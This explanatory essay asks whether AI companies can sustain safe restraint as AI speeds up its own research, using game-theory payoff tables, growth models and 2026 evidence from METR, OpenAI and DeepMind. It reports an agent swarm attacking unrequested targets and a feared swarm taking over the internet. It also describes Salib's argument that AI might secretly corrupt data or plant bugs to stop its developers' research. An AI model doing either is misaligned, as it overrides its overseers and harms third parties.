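# Can AI development settle into stable, safe restraint once AI improves itself?

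## The question and what would count as an answer

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and they now use AI for much of the work. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that makes better AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described its full form, a machine that can design machines better than itself. Today's form is partial. People still choose most of the goals, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's own model wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Companies and states each gain by being ahead in AI development. The question is whether they can still settle into holding it to a safe pace, or whether the incentive to get ahead will break any such arrangement.

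People who build AI systems describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (the ones with the most advanced models) signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that AI capabilities might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

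The signatories' request is fairly modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they want the ability to slow AI development, and did not call for a stop or a pause. They also disagree about whether anyone should use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seems better than a panicked response to a crisis.

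Six months earlier, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, to give regulation and society time to adjust (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). "I think so," he replied. In a separate session, Amodei said he wished the world had five to ten years, and that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that the rival he had in mind was China. He said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

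Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called this a prisoner's dilemma, and so did Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* in July 2026. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh read it differently in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which opens with the Davos exchange. They take the exchange to mean that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. In their model, once the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, "the problem is coordination, not competition". The distinction matters because promises don't help in a prisoner's dilemma but can be enough to solve a coordination problem.

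### Two games that are easy to confuse

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. The standard demonstration comes from an experiment in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the same small game a hundred times. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

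In the AI version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies each choose either to restrain themselves or to race, meaning to develop AI as fast as they can. The payoffs below are made up. Each one includes everything the company cares about in that outcome, including its own share of the harm from any disaster. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
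|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes racing a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Good intentions and better information about the other side don't help, because even a company certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing.

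The stag hunt (also called a trust game or assurance game) is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the AI companies' game would turn it into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

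Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, since 4 beats 3, and the best reply to racing is still racing. Both restraining is an equilibrium and so is both racing, and what a company should do depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's restraint. Restraining is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is more than 1 + 2*p*, which means when *p* is above one half. At 60% confidence, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40% it is 1.6 against 1.8, and a company that would love to see everyone slow down races anyway. (The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3*p* for restraint and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing stays exactly one point ahead at any level of trust.)

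The one-half threshold depends on these particular payoffs. If a lead becomes more valuable and the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back. If that payoff rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So there is no sharp natural boundary between the two games, and the same companies could move from one to the other as the value of a lead or the size of the danger changes.

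Having more than one rival also makes restraint harder. Suppose A has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the arrangement by racing. If A thinks each is 80% likely to restrain, the chance that all four do is only about 41%, and A should race. Each would have to be about 84% likely to restrain for A to do the same. This calculation is crude because real companies watch one another and don't decide independently, but it suggests how a group of fairly trustworthy actors can end up racing.

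The remarks at Davos don't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's answer looks like a stag hunter's, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give it too, because they also prefer everyone restraining (3) to everyone racing (1) and would back a pause that bound all sides. To tell the games apart, one would have to ask each company whether it would stop if its rivals had already stopped and would stay stopped whatever it did. Anthropic came closer to answering that in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

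But a company that means to race also has reason to make such statements, because in either table it gains if it can talk its rival into restraint. Its payoff goes from 1 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 1 to 3 in the stag hunt. For *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe that Anthropic's call was genuine and gave a slowdown "zero chance". His suspicion may be wrong, but Anthropic's words alone can't dispel it.

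The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and so on. It helps in a stag hunt, where a public signature can raise *p* above the threshold even though it binds nobody. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs themselves have to change. A penalty of 2 on a company that races alone would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, since the lone racer would get 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from restraint. The tools that the signatories asked for could help in both cases, because being able to check on a rival raises confidence and makes penalties possible.

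### Four tests for an answer

Finding an equilibrium in a payoff table is only a first step toward showing that AI development can settle into stable, safe restraint. The restraint would have to pass four tests, and it could pass some but fail the rest.

Restraint has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no company or state gains by breaking the limit alone, given how the others would respond. Inspectors, fines and threats count towards this if the people responsible for carrying them out would still want to when the time came. A pause by a single company generally fails this test. Anthropic says such a pause could be achieved immediately but would accomplish little, because it would change who is in the lead without creating the wider process that is missing.

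Restraint has to be robust, which means it survives shocks and changing conditions. Suppose two companies are level with each other, both are restraining, and their payoffs are those of the stag hunt. One then discovers a research method that raises its payoff from racing alone from 3 to 5. It now does better by racing whatever its rival does, and if the rival foresees this, it does better by racing too. Before the discovery, the truce was self-enforcing, and it may also have been easy to reach and safe while it lasted. But it depended on the companies staying level, and AI that speeds up AI research is an obvious way for one to pull ahead.

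The equilibrium also has to be reachable from the present situation. In the stag hunt, when both companies are racing, the first to restrain itself sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0 until the other follows, so a good equilibrium can exist with nobody willing to take the first step towards it. Anthropic says a real pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic also notes that arms-control regimes such as the one for intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades to build, and doubts that the world has that long. Financial interests are another obstacle, as Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on the AI story. In January, Transformer observed that the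 AI company heads were appealing for international help at Davos in the same week that Canada's prime minister described a rupture in the international order there.

Finally, restraint has to be safe, which requires an acceptably low risk of disaster. A limit can slow everyone down and hold for decades but still fail this test. The arithmetic is easiest to see in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, written after several company heads had called for a slowdown in September 2026. They compare the frontier with a safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily as that knowledge improves. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and tends to rise with the distance above it.

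Suppose a company at full speed adds one unit of distance a year, and the hazard one unit above the threshold is 4% a year (these figures are also invented). The rivals agree to stay exactly one unit above the threshold, moving up only as fast as safety does, and all of them comply. Development slows, but the chance of a disaster within twenty years is still about 55%. Companies might accept such a limit more readily than the public would, because the firms in this model consider only the future profits they would lose in a disaster, not other people's losses.

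### A ceiling, a pause and a moving pace

"Restraint" can mean a permanent cap on AI development, a temporary pause, or a limit on its speed. The difference matters because there may be an equilibrium for one kind of restraint but not for another.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, then in every equilibrium the frontier stops at or before the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further has fallen to the level of the hazard. Roughly, if another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 5%, the firms may keep going until the hazard reaches 5% a year. This limit may not be the one an outsider would choose. The result also depends heavily on stopping being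 irreversible. A firm that stops in the model never has to worry that its rival will stop and later start again, but real companies can restart whenever they like.

A pause works differently if existing systems are already dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, systems above the safety threshold remain dangerous even when nobody improves them, and the hazard falls only as safety catches up. If the frontier is again one unit above the threshold, safety advances at a quarter of full development speed, and the hazard is proportional to the distance, the pause has to last four years. The hazard starts at 4% a year and falls to zero, and the total chance of disaster is a little under 8%. Pausing is much safer than the twenty-year arrangement above, and starting earlier would have made the pause both shorter and safer. A pause also needs rules, and Anthropic says that a credible one must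 specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Pacing means continuing development, but no faster than safety work can keep up. In the same model, companies that move exactly along the threshold run no risk and keep earning more as their systems improve. This gives pacing one clear advantage over a fixed ceiling. Once safety has risen past a fixed ceiling, a company could profit safely by going a little further, so it no longer has a reason to keep to the limit. Under pacing, the limit would have risen along with safety.

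A ceiling can have the advantage over a moving pace when the parties can't see one another well. Under a ceiling, any training of a more capable system is a breach. Under a moving pace everyone is still training, so an inspector has to judge how fast each company is going, and the parties have to agree on where the safety threshold lies. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because the longer a cheating company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

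## Recursive self-improvement and what it changes in a race

Economists who study growth treat research as a kind of production in which labour produces ideas, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The same model can describe AI that does AI research, and it gives the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating and those under which it would fade.

Let C be capability, here meaning how much useful work AI software gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. The percentage growth rate of capability is then

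k × L^a ÷ C^b

where k is a constant, a is how much extra labour helps, and b is how quickly ideas get harder. If a is 0.55, doubling the labour raises the growth rate by 46%, not 100%, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If b is 0.35, each doubling of capability makes the next percentage gain about 27% harder.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire, and with a fixed staff, progress slows as C rises. Once AI supplies the labour, L rises with C, because software that is twice as capable can do twice as much research on the same chips. Substituting C for L makes the growth rate proportional to C raised to the power a − b, so progress accelerates if a − b is positive and slows if it is negative.

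With a at 0.55 and b at 0.35, the power is +0.2, and each doubling of capability takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months and the tenth about three and a half. The doubling times add up to a finite total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, so the model predicts an unlimited number of doublings within that time. Nothing real grows without limit, so the model presumably stops being true before then, when developers run short of chips, electricity or ideas.

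If ideas get harder to find at a faster rate, with b at 0.75, the power is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The tenth takes about three and a half years, and the first ten take 20 years, compared with less than six in the accelerating case. Progress never stops, but there is no explosion even though AI does all the research.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a general version of this result. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if its absolute rate of improvement rises at least as fast as capability raised to some exponent above 1, but not if the exponent is 1 or less and the multiplier in front stays bounded. (Their exponent is one more than the figure used above, so +0.2 becomes 1.2.) They suggest estimating the exponent from logged benchmark scores, and they show how limits on electrical power,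 cooling and memory bandwidth could rule out a runaway. But capability has no natural unit, so a test score and the length of task a model can complete may give different exponents for the same years of progress. They list the choice of measure among their framework's limitations.

### Do chips hold it back?

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power (compute). A huge number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. This is the source of the 0.55 above. In this model, quadrupling the labour on the same chips makes progress only about 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times the labour.

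A stricter bottleneck would limit the gains more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considers the case where coding can't substitute at all for the rest of the work. If the rest initially took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double total output, including code. But Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic says its engineers' quarterly code output has grown about eightfold in a few years. So either the bottleneck isn't that strict or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

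One reply to the compute objection is that the stock of chips can grow too. If compute rises in step with capability, because better AI earns the money to buy it, the two exponents in Tadepalli's model add up to 1. With b at 0.75, the power is then +0.25 instead of −0.2, so progress accelerates, whereas on fixed hardware it would fade even though ideas are equally hard to find. But factories and power lines take years to build, so compute may not keep up for long. Another reply is that AI researchers can use less compute on experiments by testing ideas at a smaller scale, choosing better ones and catching mistakes before an expensive run. That helps, but it's hard to say how much, since some ideas can only be judged at full scale.

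Evidence from the AI companies doesn't settle whether bottlenecks will slow progress. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view changed several times during the work.

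### What happened in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

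The estimate is rough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and that Anthropic's own benchmark index gives 1.9. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't equal the company's.

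METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would account for part of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because training compute covers the runs that produce models, not the experiments that come before them. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic provided them, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

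OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October the company's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. To keep the agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Still, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that more activity doesn't prove science is moving faster, and that work the agents present as finished can need a lot of correction.

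OpenAI also gives AI less credit for its recent progress than METR gives AI for Anthropic's. Its models improved much faster at predicting text in 2026, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found less still, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than three quarters of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. In the same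 month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote on X that the model was built into its own development, and that the process speeds up when a team asks for a quota of the model's time instead of chips.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster after April, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The test couldn't distinguish a 30% speed-up from none, so it can't rule out a modest one. Executives also have reasons to promote their models that the people writing a safety report don't share. There may also be a real difference between the companies, which would matter a good deal in a race.

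Full recursive self-improvement would also need AI to decide what to work on, and the agents do little of that so far. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings, using a framework from the research group Epoch AI. Help Net Security reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. TechRadar reports that the agents are still weak at research judgment and planning experiments. The models speed up much of the routine work, but people still do some of the work that full recursive self-improvement would hand to AI.

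Observers draw opposite conclusions from this record. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations rest on benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks that a machine can grade. On real tasks inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

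Neither reading establishes whether a − b is positive or negative. As AI takes over a rising share of the labour, progress speeds up for a while, however quickly ideas get harder to find. A company's pace could double during this transition, then fall once AI was doing all the work. So the 2026 evidence strongly supports partial recursive self-improvement, but it is little help in predicting whether progress would keep accelerating under the full form.

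### What rivals would notice

Even moderate feedback changes what it means to be ahead. Suppose two companies follow the same curve six months apart, and the follower's next doubling takes a year. The leader's advantage in capability changes even though it stays six months ahead.

| Power of capability in the growth rate | Leader's capability relative to follower's, now | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
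| +0.2 | 1.40 times | 2.76 times |
| 0 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| −0.2 | 1.43 times | 1.23 times |

With positive feedback, a six-month lead grows from a modest advantage into a very large one, and a rival that expects this may consider attacking before the gap opens. With negative feedback, the follower nearly catches up without any special effort. The lead can also grow beyond six months if the leader uses revenue from its better AI to buy more chips, an effect the table leaves out.

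On the same numbers, others also get less warning as progress accelerates. If inspectors visit every six months, a company on the accelerating curve improves by 40% between visits now and by 176% in five years, so a schedule that works today could become useless. Anyone who cheated on an agreed pace would also gain more before the others reacted. Even a smooth overall trend gives poor warning of new abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki tracks progress by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and models below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Nobody could tell beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI doesn't know what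 they will be.

Outsiders also learn of a change late. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the speed-up had passed that factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, even though Anthropic had invited METR in. A rival hiding a project would be unlikely to give outsiders such access.

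Which inputs decide the race also matters, because some are much easier to observe than others. Satellites can photograph the large data centres that large training runs need, but they can't detect a better algorithm or agents working on chips that a company already owns. If METR is right that training compute didn't drive the acceleration at Anthropic, an observer who watched only training compute would have missed a doubling of the pace. Tadepalli's account is more encouraging, because the more progress depends on compute for experiments, the more compute there is to count and limit. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict that compute.

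Openness can also help competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Pachocki, by contrast, disclosed OpenAI's perplexity figures, arguing that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed what competitors would learn. Both positions are reasonable, since summary figures reveal much less than a detailed account of what drives the speed-up.

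Finally, the danger may grow faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. The essay also cites a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including systems connected with the company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

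In the threshold model from the previous section, speeding up AI development raises the danger even if safety speeds up by the same factor. Suppose the frontier starts at the safety threshold and rises one unit a year while the threshold rises a quarter of a unit, and the hazard is 4% a year for every unit of distance between them. The chance of disaster within two years is about 6%. If only the frontier doubles its speed, the chance is about 13%. If AI also helps with safety research enough to double the threshold's speed, the chance is still about 11%, because the gap opens twice as fast as it did originally. Keeping the chance at 6% would require the threshold to rise five times as fast as it did originally, at 1.25 units a year. Pachocki doubts that AI's help with alignment and monitoring will be enough to match the full potential acceleration in capabilities. Companies can also shift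 people and agents to safety work. At OpenAI, the effort recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but that figure measures work done, not how much the threshold rose.

### How long a lead lasts

Several things help followers catch up, however. Employees change companies and take what they know with them. Competitors can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Spies can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. A follower also saves effort by knowing that something is possible.

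The value of a lead depends on how quickly others can catch up. If anyone with enough hardware could run something close to the best public model three months after its release, a developer would have to profit from its lead quickly.

But companies also keep some models private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. A lead measured from those models would be longer than one measured from public models, perhaps by months. Keeping a model private also protects it from distillation, because outsiders can't train on answers they never see. But withholding models loses revenue that would pay for chips, so a company can't withhold all of them for long unless investors or a government will fund it.

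A three-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, three months brings as much progress as six months used to. Copying could therefore keep every follower within three months of the leader while the gap in what their systems can do keeps growing. How much that gap matters depends on how the leader can use it. A few months' head start on a consumer product gains some market share, but the same head start on a system that finds flaws in everyone else's software could give the leader a much larger advantage.

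### Would AI systems want to improve themselves?

So far, people have decided whether to improve AI systems. Full recursive self-improvement would hand much of that decision to the systems themselves, and two arguments hold that they might decline to self-improve. Both arguments depend on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker intends.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it in the same way that a more capable AI threatens people. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger one to collect steel. The new system may take apart the hardware on which the old one runs. Copying the old system's goal doesn't solve the problem, because a successor that gets credit only for the paperclips *it* makes is a rival. The two could share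 a single score, but training often leaves a system with goals that merely went along with the score, as evolution left people wanting food and sex and not the spread of their genes. To pass those goals on, the AI would have to find them in its own network first, and that is one of the hard parts of alignment for people too. (Salib talks of AI systems fearing things as shorthand for acting as if they did.)

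The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and aligning its successors. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the most likely is that AI sees the risk first and solves alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can do frontier AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. AI systems would then stop improving themselves at roughly human level until they or people solved alignment. The frightening orders, in which AI can align its successors early, would require alignment to be fairly easy, in which case people would probably have solved it too. Salib sees one dangerous exception, a narrow system that is superb at AI research but has no awareness of its own goals.

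Competition might still push AI systems to improve themselves against their wishes. Salib answers that they could coordinate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, identical copies would choose alike, and there would be few of them at first. They might even corrupt data or plant bugs in the code to stop people from improving AI, which Salib presents as a way AI could save humanity from itself. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already out of their control, and they would have to hope that it sabotaged only dangerous research.

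Readers of Salib's essay objected that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. They argued that a system could get well beyond human level by running on faster chips, making temporary copies that it deletes after each task, or training narrow tools to work for it. Salib replied that such steps are less likely to produce transformative gains, and that improvements big enough to worry people should worry an AI too. This reply may overlook that many safe steps could add up to a large one, and that a system that expects a rival or a shutdown might accept some risk anyway.

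*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), an older paper by the economist Joshua Gans, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, any agent can take everything from a weaker one, and an AI whose only goal is to have paperclips begins with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI from the start and would put everything it had into becoming stronger. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist switched off, because it would end up with no paperclips if it switched the specialist on and some if it didn't.

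Gans raises two objections to this. The first is that the paperclip AI might be able to design its successor to be rewarded for handing over the resources. Gans answers that the successor could never be sure its job was finished, and would keep accumulating power just in case, since being switched off is irreversible. The second objection is more damaging. If an AI can improve *itself* while keeping its original goals, it doesn't need a specialist, and the restraint disappears. Gans says the paper can't settle whether that is possible. Salib rejects both assumptions the result depends on, that self-improvement requires separate specialists and that an AI couldn't align them.

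Even if Gans is right, the result offers little help with an AI race. The paperclip AI in the model won't create a specialist in gaining power, but it will switch on specialists in research because it can control them. Research therefore still feeds back into capability, and in the real world better research is one of the main ways to gain power.

Salib's argument would have broader implications if it held, but the acceleration of 2026 doesn't depend on AI systems choosing anything. They write code and monitor training runs because people ask them to, and Salib doesn't count improvement that people drive as self-improvement. An AI's reluctance wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. A company whose model declined to work on its successor could retrain it or use a different one, and would face the same pressure to do so as to avoid any other delay.

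## The argument that rivals will race whatever the danger

The pressure that would lead a company to retrain a reluctant model also works against the company's own caution. The argument that this pressure wins however great the danger has four premises:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI first gains a large advantage over everyone else.
2. Care costs speed, so a careful developer is less likely to be first.
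3. No one can enforce a promise to be careful.
4. One developer's caution lowers the total risk too little to repay it for the position it loses.

If all four hold, each developer does best by racing, even if every developer understands the danger and fears it.

A working paper by Dasdan (2025), *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches the same conclusion from five conditions and argues that coordinating on AI is harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons was. But one condition is that each actor does better by defecting, which is most of what the argument is supposed to prove. The premises above are more useful because readers can check each one separately.

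### The winner's advantage

The strong form of the first premise is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. According to the argument, AGI could do most of the work in an economy, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. The winner of the race would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely.

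Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, the winner needs a long lead, which they argue would be hard to get. Followers can catch up by copying or theft, as the previous section described, and AI companies are poorly protected against theft by states. The companies reach only about level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level can withstand the best-resourced states. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for a country to make them quickly. A country that saw itself losing might sabotage or attack the leader before the lead became decisive.

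They accept that AI which keeps finding better algorithms could still open up a large lead. In the growth model from the previous section, a six-month lead became much more valuable when the power of capability was +0.2 and less valuable when it was −0.2. So part of this dispute depends on the value of that power, which nobody has measured well.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even an AGI that did what its makers intended could be misused, provoke a preventive war or gradually take over decisions from people. They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. This gives the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier, in which racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. The added danger alone doesn't make racing irrational for either side, so their case against racing also depends on their claim that a state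 can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or deterrence. They leave open what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

Doubts that the winner could dominate the world also matter less if the people in charge don't share them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that key decision-makers appear to believe that winning would decide the fate of humanity, and that this belief drives competition whether or not it is true. Companies can also race just for market leadership, which is worth a great deal.

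### Safety against speed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face a similar trade-off if they think other countries won't adopt comparable measures.

Companies can profit from some kinds of care, however. Customers don't want a model that makes costly mistakes, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It doesn't expect the same for rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily see a company preventing them, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The premise is therefore too broad, but it holds for the prevention of rare catastrophes, which is the kind of care that matters most here.

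*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off as a simple contest. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, and if the AI fails there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI works. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

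Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose safety *s*, each wins half the time, and winning is worth *s*. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, which adds *s* points to its expected payoff. But its AI also becomes one point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it wins, which subtracts half a point. The two effects balance when *s* is one half. At any higher level of safety, each team would gain by lowering its own, so they end up with a 50% chance of disaster.

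More knowledge makes disaster more likely. Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities. If the stronger team chose a safety level higher than its lead, the weaker one could overtake it by taking almost no precautions, and would be willing to, because at enmity 1 losing the race is as bad for it as a disaster. So the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead. The two capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the lead averages one third. Average safety is therefore also one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. The other cases follow from the paper's formulas.

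| Chance of disaster (maximum capability 1) | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
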